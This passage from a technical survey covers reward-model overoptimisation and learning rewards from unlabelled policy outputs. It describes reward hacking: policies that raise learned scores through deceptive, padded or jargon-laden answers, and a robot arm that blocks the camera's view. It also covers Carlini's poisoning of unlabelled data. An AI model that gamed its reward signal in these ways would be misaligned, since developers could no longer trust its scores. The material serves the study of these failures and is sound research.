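which is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of 1/β. The same applies to the error. At β = 1, the mean learned reward rises by 2, of which 1 is true reward and 1 is error. At β = 0.5, it rises by 4, of which 2 is true reward and 2 is error.

So the policy improves, but by only half as much as its scores rise. The reward model's errors averaged zero on the reference policy's outputs, so a test on those outputs would have found no bias. But at β = 0.5, it overestimates the reward of the trained policy's outputs by two points on average. Half of these outputs score above 4, compared with only about one in 430 of the reference policy's outputs.

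The KL divergence in this example is 1/β², so the true reward grows in proportion to the square root of the divergence. With a perfect reward model, the gain for a given divergence would be √2 (about 1.4) times as large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that this larger gain is the upper limit for any policy when true rewards are independent and normal.

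Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the average true reward at each level of learned reward. With independent normal errors it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \hat r\,] = \hat r\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

which is half the learned reward when the two variances are equal. This average is the same for the reference policy and the trained one. The weight exp(r̂/β) is equal for all outputs with the same score, so training changes how often the policy reaches a score but not the mix of good and bad outputs at that score.

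Whether optimisation helps therefore depends on how the average true reward of the reference policy's outputs changes at high scores. If the average keeps rising with the score, further optimisation improves the policy. If the average falls among the highest-scoring outputs, strong enough optimisation makes the policy worse. This argument applies to each prompt separately and assumes that the policy is the exact optimum.

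### Correlated errors, rare errors and heavy tails

Errors in the learned reward are seldom independent of the true reward. For instance, an invented detail makes a summary worse but may also make it more convincing, so the error tends to be large where the true reward is low.

If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the exponential formula changes the mean true reward by (*a* + *c*)/β and the mean error by (*b* + *c*)/β. For example, with β = 1, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1, the mean true reward does not change, but the mean learned reward rises by 3. If *c* is −1.5 instead, the mean true reward falls by 0.5, and the mean learned reward still rises by 2.

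Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study selection above a threshold instead, keeping only outputs with a learned reward greater than *m*. As *m* grows, the average true reward approaches

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m .$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward varies more than the error. This makes *a* + *c* always positive, so the true reward cannot fall. The true and learned rewards still become uncorrelated among the selected outputs, so the learned reward gradually stops being useful for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the true reward keeps rising.

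If the errors are jointly normal, the average true reward is a linear function of the learned reward, so optimisation either helps throughout or harms throughout. Such errors can't explain a true reward that first rises and then falls. That pattern requires a reward model that is right about most outputs and badly wrong about some of the highest-scoring ones. An error that is the same for every output does no harm, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

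Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good output and many rare bad ones that the judge overrates. A slightly richer version produces the rise and fall. Suppose the reference policy produces three kinds of answer:

- ordinary answers, 89.9% of the total, with a true and a learned reward of 0
- good answers, 10%, with a true and a learned reward of 1
- deceptive answers, 0.1%, with a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 3

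The exponential formula then gives these averages:

| Policy | Share of deceptive answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| β = 0.25 | 96.2% | 2.92 | −1.89 |

The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the reference policy's answers, and modest optimisation nearly doubles the true reward. Stronger optimisation produces mostly deceptive answers. At β = 0.25, these form a dense, uniform cluster, so a semi-supervised learner would have little basis for detecting them.

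The danger also depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average learned reward while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero and its true reward does not improve.

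If the error exceeds any value *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*², one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time and chooses one of these outputs the other 1% has an average error of at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. In the normal example, a divergence of 4 produced an average error of 2. Choosing outputs with errors above a million 0.001% of the time also gives an average of at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015, so the KL penalty barely restrains such a policy.

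Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

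Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the true reward is smallest. As the threshold on the learned reward rises, the average true reward falls towards zero, its minimum. For one choice of tail, doubling a high threshold cuts this average to about a quarter. The fall is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so tail weight alone doesn't determine how much true reward is lost once errors depend on the true reward.

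Real reward models may not have such extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a language model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Outputting the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They caution that errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so light tails alone don't guarantee that optimisation is safe.

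### Chains of unlabelled outputs

Developers often save samples throughout training. Because the policy's outputs change gradually, these samples can form chains that link quite different outputs.

In the earlier label propagation example, the unlabelled response E got a value of 0.09, close to its true reward of 0, because its edge to the bad response B had weight 1 and its edge to the good response G had weight only 0.1. Now suppose G is a concise summary and E is a padded one with an invented detail. The old reward model overvalues length, so the policy moves from summaries like G towards summaries like E. Along the way, it generates a chain of three unlabelled summaries, each similar to the next, and every edge in the chain has weight 1.

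In the electrical version of the method, each of the chain's four edges is a 1-ohm resistor. The chain therefore has a resistance of 4 ohms and a conductance of 0.25. With *k* such chains,

$$f_E = \frac{0.1 + 0.25k}{1.1 + 0.25k} .$$

One chain raises E's value from 0.09 to 0.26. The three summaries in the chain get 0.81, 0.63 and 0.44, so the value falls in small steps and no single edge looks wrong. Four chains raise E's value to 0.52, enough to classify it as good, and eight raise it to 0.68. The 24 unlabelled outputs in those eight chains have reversed the prediction for E without anyone changing a label or judging a new summary, although E still resembles B much more closely than it resembles G.

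The harm comes from having chains on only one side. If eight similar chains also linked E to B, E's value would be 0.41, and the method would still classify it as bad. A policy trained against the old model is unlikely to produce those chains, because the outputs near B have low learned rewards. The example is a calculation with numbers chosen for convenience. The chains it includes could also be missing, for instance if the developer keeps only the final policy's outputs, or if the policy jumps straight from one style to another.

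Neural networks can also spread labels along chains. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed this in image classifiers that learn from pseudo-labels. A series of unlabelled images connected a labelled image to an image of a different class. The classifier first learned the labelled image, then gave its close neighbours the same label with high confidence and trained on them. This repeated along the series until the last image got the wrong label. In one training run that Carlini plotted, this took about 80 passes through the data. An image with no such series leading to it got its correct label.

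Altering 0.1% of the unlabelled data succeeded in 67% of trials, and altering 0.5% succeeded in 91%. The classifiers' overall accuracy stayed the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

More accurate methods were also more vulnerable. The three most accurate, including FixMatch, failed in more than 80% of trials in one comparison, while four older methods rarely failed. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more meaning from the unlabelled data, which would make them more sensitive to what those data contain. More labels often helped, but on one dataset FixMatch failed in seven of eight trials with 40 labels and again with 4,000.

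A deliberate attacker chooses which example to corrupt and arranges the unlabelled data accordingly. With a policy in training, any chains are a by-product of its search for higher scores, so a perfect chain is less likely. However, a policy may supply all of the unlabelled data rather than the attacker's 0.1%, and its chains tend to end at outputs that the reward model overrates. An error about a whole style of answer also affects much of what the next policy produces, whereas an attacker's single misclassified image may hardly matter in use.

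### Evidence from trained policies

An early example comes from Atari games, where the score provides a true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The learned reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply. The paper also cites Atari agents trained successfully with learned rewards, and it attributes failures like this one to freezing the reward model, which prevents anyone from correcting the loopholes the agent finds.

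Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the true reward. It labelled comparisons for smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the team then optimised against those. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

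$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. By the first formula, the true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

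"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in true reward mainly to the policy leaving the region covered by the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Independent normal errors in the reward model would produce only a steady rise in true reward. True reward fell less with larger reward models. A stronger KL penalty did not give a higher true reward at the same KL divergence. It acted much like stopping the training early, although the paper warns that this result may depend on its settings.

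Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In one of two versions, they applied the exponential formula directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. In both versions, the best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

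Their theory gives a limit proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\;\log M\}},$$

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence and *M* the number of comparisons, leaving out constants. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of this limit by only about 40%. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, further optimisation can't raise the limit, although it continues to change the policy's outputs.

Experiments with other kinds of reward show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions, a separate test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training rubrics kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged the answers, and accuracy eventually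 collapsed while the reward kept rising. Adding true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show how well it will work when a policy is trained against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The policy's rating from a stronger judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the step where it had fallen to 501, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the first judge was rated 542, although its peak had been lower than 803. The paper also found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not be the best one to train against.

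Most of these experiments report average rewards, but semi-supervised learning depends on how the outputs are distributed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured this distribution for a model trained on legal questions. The learned reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero, so the answers became no more correct. They grew by 87 words on average, and their lengths clustered tightly at the maximum the system allowed. Citations and legal jargon, nearly absent before training, became common in some answers. Singhal and colleagues found that answer lengths before and after training sometimes barely overlap, so a learner may find two well-separated clusters that reflect only the stage of training.

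Not every policy exploits its reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four other language models, so that its probabilities matched how often the answers were right, and then froze it. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers from the new policy, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Answers grew longer, but the reward did not rise with length. This fits the exponential formula, by which a reward model that is correct on average at every score remains so after training. The test was fairly short and used questions with definite answers. The policy was trained on groups of eight answers, and it could learn little from the 57% of groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong.

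The problem can grow when developers train the reward model and the policy together. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls this "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the data, and features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

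Repeated optimisation could quickly make some answers rare in the unlabelled data. Suppose two styles of answer are equally good and equally common, but the reward model scores one of them a point higher. At β = 0.5, optimisation makes the overrated style 7.4 times as common as the other. If the developer keeps the original reference policy and the error stays the same, the ratio stays at 7.4 in later rounds. If the developer instead uses the latest policy as the reference in each round, the ratio grows to 55 after two rounds and about 400 after three. A sample of 1,000 outputs would then contain only two or three answers in the underrated style.

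## What a policy's outputs reveal about the true reward

Unlabelled outputs can improve a reward model's estimate of the true reward only if they contain information that the learner hasn't already used. There is a simple argument that the outputs of a policy trained against the learned reward provide no new evidence about the true reward, however many there are.

### Why the outputs add no evidence

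The argument is a derivation from how training works, not a published theorem or an experimental result. It has three premises:

1. The true reward affects the policy only through the labels that developers used to fit the learned reward.
2. The learner already has those labels, the reference policy and the prompts.
3. The outputs come with no new observations of the world.

If all three hold, the learner could fit the same reward model, train the same policy and sample the outputs itself, so the outputs would give it no new information about the judge's preferences.

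In symbols, let *R* be the unknown true reward, *D* the labels, *K* the prompts and reference policy, and *Y* the outputs. Once *D* and *K* are fixed, training depends only on random numbers that have nothing to do with *R*. The outputs are therefore equally probable whatever the true reward is, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid Y, D, K) = P(R \mid D, K)\,\frac{P(Y \mid R, D, K)}{P(Y \mid D, K)} = P(R \mid D, K).$$

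Suppose the labels leave a 70% chance that the judge prefers long summaries and a 30% chance that the judge doesn't care about length. The developer trains a policy on those labels, and 95% of its summaries are long. The same labels would have produced the same policy in either case, so the chance stays at 70% however many summaries the policy writes. If a semi-supervised learner sees those summaries and becomes 90% sure that the judge prefers long ones, the extra confidence comes from its assumptions about how the density of the data relates to reward.

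The argument is about evidence, so a learner with limited computing power may still gain by doing more computation on the evidence it already has. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, for instance, the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one. But the improvement comes from the consistency requirement, which the learner could also impose on text it sampled from the reference policy.

### Other routes from the judge to the policy

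The true reward can also influence a policy through human choices that are effectively extra labels but that the learner hasn't recorded. For example, developers often compare several versions of a policy and keep the one that people like best. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about people's preferences, far less than thousands of labelled comparisons can. If people instead filter or edit thousands of individual outputs, the resulting text can carry much more information.

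The learner may also lack the labels used to train the policy's reward model. For example, a company that compares outputs from another company's model before and after training learns something about that company's labels, along with the errors of that company's reward model. This could be one reason Xu and colleagues got useful unlabelled data from six outside language models, if the developers of those models had trained them on other preference data.

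### Predicting causes and predicting effects

Research on causality reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. The distribution of causes therefore gives no information about the mechanism. When a learner predicts an effect from its cause, unlabelled inputs provide information only about that distribution, so they shouldn't help.

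Anticausal learning means predicting a cause from its effect. For example, a person who means to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so predicting the intended digit from the image is anticausal. The distribution of images depends on both the digits people intend and how they write them, so it can contain information about which digit the writer of an image intended. The cluster assumption is one way to use that information.

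Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. In a comparison on eight datasets, semi-supervised methods helped on most of those where the label caused some of the inputs or shared a hidden cause with them, but did not help significantly on the one causal dataset, where the inputs caused the label. Self-training showed the same pattern on 26 other datasets, only three of which were causal.

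Their results for numerical predictions were clearer. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets). On nine causal datasets, there was no sign of a benefit (p = 0.65). The evidence is still fairly weak, because there were few causal datasets and Schölkopf and colleagues had to use their judgement to decide which datasets were causal.

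*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) extended the analysis to language. Summarising is causal because someone writes the summary from the article. Predicting the sentiment of a film review is anticausal because the reviewer's opinion shaped the review. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points across 55 published results on causal tasks, compared with 1.70 points across 50 on anticausal tasks. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011).

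The gains on causal tasks had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so performance improved substantially on some tasks and fell on others. Jin and colleagues also warn that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that the published results may be a biased selection.

In a separate experiment, they chose the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then corrupted whichever version they had chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data improved predictions of the effect by 1.8 to 4.1 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text, and predictions of the cause by 38 points. The method may have exaggerated this gap, because it trained the model on the unlabelled text to repair corrupted sentences, a skill needed only for predicting the cause.

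### Inputs that mix causes and effects

Many inputs contain both causes and effects of the label. For example, a doctor diagnosing a disease considers risk factors that may cause it, such as smoking, and symptoms that result from it. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the useful information is then how the effects are distributed given the causes. Their conditional cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster of effects, once the causes are taken into account, share a label.

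For example, suppose the effect is half the cause in one class and minus half the cause in the other, and the causes lie near −4 and 4. The point (4, 2) is then closer to (4, −2), which is in the other class, than to (−4, −2), which is in its own. An ordinary clustering method splits the data into a left and a right group and mislabels about half the points. A method that fits a separate line to each class can find the correct labels.

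Von Kügelgen and colleagues built a version of self-training on this idea. It beat a supervised baseline on all five datasets, three synthetic and two medical. On heart disease, it raised accuracy from 53% to 72%, although an ordinary transductive SVM reached 75%.

In reward learning, the prompt is a cause, so collecting more prompts doesn't help us learn what makes a good answer. Collecting many responses to the same prompt might help, if something related to quality influenced those responses.

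### The direction of a judgement

A rater reads a response before scoring it. Jin and colleagues treat a task as causal when other people label the text, and as anticausal when the label is the author's own prior intention. Judging a response is therefore a causal task, and more unlabelled responses shouldn't help with it.

However, people usually write with some idea of quality in mind. A programmer answering a question online is mostly trying to give working code, and the programmer's skill affects both the text and the score a judge would give it. Human-written text may therefore contain clusters that reflect quality, which could partly explain why Stack Exchange posts were useful to Wang and colleagues. A reference policy learns from such text, so its outputs may preserve some of these clusters, such as careful explanations and careless ones.

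After training, the learned reward helps determine which responses are common, so predicting the learned reward from the responses is an anticausal task. A semi-supervised method could predict the learned reward very well and still learn nothing about the true reward. A developer who tested the new reward model by its agreement with the old one would see that result as progress. Any clusters that reflect quality come from the reference policy, and the learner can look for them in that policy's outputs, before optimisation distorts them.

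### Learning from demonstrators

The first premise fails completely for a demonstrator who pursues the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator follows the exponential formula for the optimal policy, but with the true reward in place of the learned one. If the reference policy produces two styles of summary equally often and the demonstrator writes the first 7.4 times as often as the second, then at β = 0.5 the first style's true reward is one point higher. In a trained policy's outputs, the same ratio indicates a one-point difference in learned reward. The two sets of summaries could be identical, so the learner needs information about who or what produced them.

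Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, used inverse reinforcement learning to train simulated robots that could observe the reward in some settings but not in others. In one task, a cheetah-like robot received a reward for jumping a 0.2-metre wall, then had to learn to jump a 0.5-metre wall without any reward. Their method, S3G, works as follows:

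1. Train a policy on the true reward in the labelled settings and record its attempts as demonstrations.
2. Run a second policy in the unlabelled settings and record its attempts.
3. Fit a reward function under which the demonstrations are probable compared with the other attempts.
4. Train the second policy on this reward, then repeat from step 2.

For an attempt τ with learned reward r̂(τ), step 3 maximises the average over the demonstrations of

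$$\hat r(\tau) - \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\hat r(\tau')},$$

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. Fitting raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of other attempts that currently score highly. S3G can't list every attempt, so it estimates *Z* from the attempts that both policies have made. The second policy's outputs are useful here because they show which other behaviour the current reward function rates highly.

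These were the success rates over a wide range of settings:

| Task | Policy trained only in labelled settings | Policy trained on a reward model fitted to the labels | S3G | Policy trained on the true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

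In a fourth task, which used camera images, S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%. In the first two tasks, S3G outperformed training on the true reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward was easier to learn from because it gave the policy more guidance on the way to the goal.

The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward in the labelled settings, so they contained no information about that reward beyond what the labels already provided. S3G did better than the fitted reward model because it used experience from the new settings and relied on the assumption that success there would resemble success in the labelled ones. A human demonstrator could add evidence that the labels don't contain.

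### Treating the policy's outputs as unlabelled

The simplest way to contrast demonstrations with a policy's attempts is to train a classifier to tell them apart, and reward the policy when the classifier labels its attempts as demonstrations. A well-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). This approach works while the policy is failing, but once the policy starts to succeed, the classifier is trained to label successful attempts as failures. It can do this only by relying on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting, which leaves the policy little useful reward to learn from.

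*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2020) treats the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations and 100 attempts, and half of the attempts succeed. If every attempt counts as a failure, the failure set contains 50 actual failures and 50 successes. If the demonstrations resemble the policy's successes, subtracting half of the demonstrations from that set removes the 50 successes and leaves the 50 actual failures.

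In general, let η be the share of successes among the attempts. Let *L*₁ be the classifier's average loss on a set of inputs if the correct label is "success", and *L*₀ the same if it is "failure". The classifier minimises

$$\eta\,L_1(\text{demonstrations}) + \max\big\{-b,\; L_0(\text{attempts}) - \eta\,L_0(\text{demonstrations})\big\}.$$

The difference inside the braces estimates the loss on the actual failures. A real loss can't be negative, but a neural network can push this estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. The lower limit −*b* restricts how far the estimate can fall, and *b* allows for some noise in small batches.

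Xu and Denil also adapted the method to protect an ordinary reward model by training the classifier to recognise states in which the reward model is reliable. The states with known rewards are the positive examples, and the states that the policy visits are unlabelled. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 or less that the reward model is reliable in a state, the policy gets no reward for that state. Xu and Denil tested both versions on a simulated walker and on a robot arm that used camera images to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another.

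With an ordinary reward model, the arm learned to get high scores by hiding parts of the scene from the camera. In the lifting task it dropped the object but kept its gripper out of view, and in the stacking task it blocked the camera's view of the cubes. Taking the lowest score from several reward models didn't solve the problem, because none of them was reliable in these states. With the positive-unlabelled classifier, the policy did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward, and also learned to stack the cubes. A classifier that treated every state the policy visited as unreliable did worse on both arm tasks.

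This success depends on information that the policy's outputs don't contain. The known rewards or demonstrations come from outside, and so does η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and chose it by trial, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. In the imitation experiments with the robot arm, performance eventually levelled off or declined. A developer could estimate η by judging a random sample of outputs, but with 100 judgements the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The classifier may also reject a good new strategy because it looks unlike the labelled examples.

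### Facts from the environment

Some outputs contain new observations. A policy that runs code can record test results, and one that uses a search engine can record what it found. The learner could not have predicted these facts from the labels and the reference policy, so the third premise fails.

Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct, correct programs always pass the tests, and incorrect ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to 83%. If training increases the pass rate of incorrect programs to 80%, a pass raises the probability only to 56%. Test results are still evidence about the true reward, but that evidence weakens as the policy learns to pass the tests without solving the problem.

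### Knowledge that a pre-trained model already has

A pre-trained language model may know more about correctness than a reward model has learned from its labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to extract this knowledge without any trusted labels. Their method looks for labels that a pre-trained model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For inputs *z*ᵢ and proposed labels *y*ᵢ, it maximises

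$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid z_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

where α sets the balance between the two terms. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. Without the second term, the method could give every input the same label, which would be very easy to predict.

The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the total, and occasionally one that doesn't. A model fine-tuned on the resulting labels judged solutions to school maths problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. It reached 68.0% accuracy when choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, compared with 65.5% after training on ordinary human labels.

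Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of responses in this way and trained a reward model on them. They then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. These scores came from another learned reward model, so the comparison may miss errors that the reward models share.

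These results are compatible with the argument that a policy's outputs add no evidence about the true reward. The model's knowledge came from human writing during pre-training, and a learner that has the reference policy already has access to it. The unlabelled examples only help to elicit it. The method can't find a preference that nothing in the model's pre-training makes likely. For example, when Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method's labels were no better than guesses.

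Much simpler methods do almost as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model reuse its own predictions as examples and removed contradictions between them. Fine-tuning on the results closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on about 2,000 correct labels. With about 30,000 training examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed. This suggests the unsupervised methods bring out existing knowledge but can't replace labels that teach the model something new.

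Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that unsupervised elicitation methods often pick up whatever feature is most prominent to the model. When they changed maths prompts so that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. With political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. In a trained policy's outputs, the prominent feature could easily be length or a confident tone.

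Other methods, including TraPO, base the reward on agreement among a model's own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes their core assumption that consistent answers tend to be correct. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, so voting reinforces the mistake. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting helped only models specialised in maths, and that rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting it tested.

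Policies can also exploit rewards learned without labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against models that score each step of a solution, and policies exploited both the unsupervised and the supervised versions.

It is unclear whether methods like Wen and colleagues' would work on a model that training has already corrupted. The Alignment Project's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a list of research problems from an international fund, includes the open question of whether the method can train away an adversarial, misaligned starting point. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong, but they gave that handful of labels to an ordinary pre-trained model. If a policy has learned to treat padding as quality, labels that favour padding could be both consistent and easy for it to predict.

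### Where the policy has gone

Even when a policy's outputs provide no new information about the true reward, they show which responses the reward model will have to score. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that knowing the distribution of inputs can reduce a learner's average error even on a causal task, because it shows where accuracy matters most. Suppose a reward model is right about 90% of plain summaries and 60% of padded ones. If 5% of the summaries are padded, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. If a trained policy makes 95% of them padded, accuracy falls to 61.5%. Counting padded summaries reveals the shift toward padding without new labels, but measuring the two accuracies requires labels.

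The outputs also include answers that exploit the reward model's errors, alongside real improvements. In the earlier example, deceptive answers made up 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs and 19.8% of the trained policy's at β = 0.5. A judge who read 20 answers would have a 2% chance of seeing at least one deceptive answer from the reference policy, and a 99% chance from the trained policy. Until someone judges those answers, the learner can't determine whether they became common because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

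## Experiments in which the policy learns from inferred rewards

In several experiments, researchers trained a policy on rewards that a model had inferred for the policy's own unlabelled outputs. Errors in these rewards could build up as the policy learns to exploit them. The risk depends partly on whether the model that infers the rewards changes during training. Detecting the problem requires measuring the true reward as well as the inferred one.

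### MemReward's graph of questions and answers

In the most detailed of these experiments, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, trained small language models on questions about maths, general knowledge and programming. They used the correct answers to only 20% of the training questions, about 1,100 out of 5,500. For the rest, a graph neural network predicted whether each output was right:

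1. Before reward training, the policy answers each labelled question several times. Each output consists of some reasoning and a final answer, and its true reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
2. Every question, piece of reasoning and answer becomes a node. Edges connect each question to the seven most similar questions and to the reasoning that the policy wrote for it, and connect each piece of reasoning to its answer.
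3. The network learns to predict the known rewards, with separate weights for each type of edge. The researchers then freeze it.
4. During policy training, each unlabelled question joins the graph through its seven most similar labelled questions. The network gives a reward of 1 to outputs that it considers more likely right than wrong, and 0 to the others.

Similarity links connect only questions, so new outputs never connect to one another, and the policy can't build the chains of outputs that cause errors in label propagation. The network never trains on unlabelled outputs, so their density can't affect its predictions. Because this design avoids the risks of retraining a reward model on data shaped by the policy, it doesn't test those risks.

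The policy learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates eight outputs for each question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)} .$$

Training makes outputs with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If all eight outputs get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

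These are the percentages of test questions that the trained policies answered correctly, for versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters:

| Rewards for the unlabelled 80% | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (labelled questions only) | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| Confidence-based self-training, in the style of FixMatch | – | 72.55 |
| A fine-tuned language model | 63.29 | 75.72 |
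| Vote among the nearest labelled questions | 64.49 | 75.97 |
| Label propagation | – | 75.97 |
| MemReward | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| True rewards | 70.47 | 79.12 |

MemReward closed 69% of the gap between training on the labelled questions alone and full supervision for the smaller model, and 39% for the larger one. Luo and colleagues describe the larger model's score as 97.3% of the fully supervised one, but training on the labelled questions alone already reached 95.6%. Of 3,329 test questions, the larger MemReward policy got 246 right that the labelled-only policy got wrong, and the reverse was true of 201. The improvement is small but statistically significant over six runs.

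Some of the alternatives had little chance of success. The vote among nearest questions depends only on the question, so all eight outputs for a question get the same reward and GRPO can't learn from them. Label propagation used the same graph of similar questions and may have had the same problem. The FixMatch-style method did distinguish between outputs, using the probability the policy gave its final answer. It kept the 30% of unlabelled outputs with the highest confidence, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained without the unlabelled questions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the policy's confidence was too poorly calibrated to provide reliable rewards.

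MemReward closed about a third of the gap when the true reward was harder to check, coming from a language model's judgement, people's choices between two chatbot responses, or partial overlap with a correct answer. In the test with human choices, the policy only had to pick the better of two existing responses, so it had no opportunity to write one that would fool a judge.

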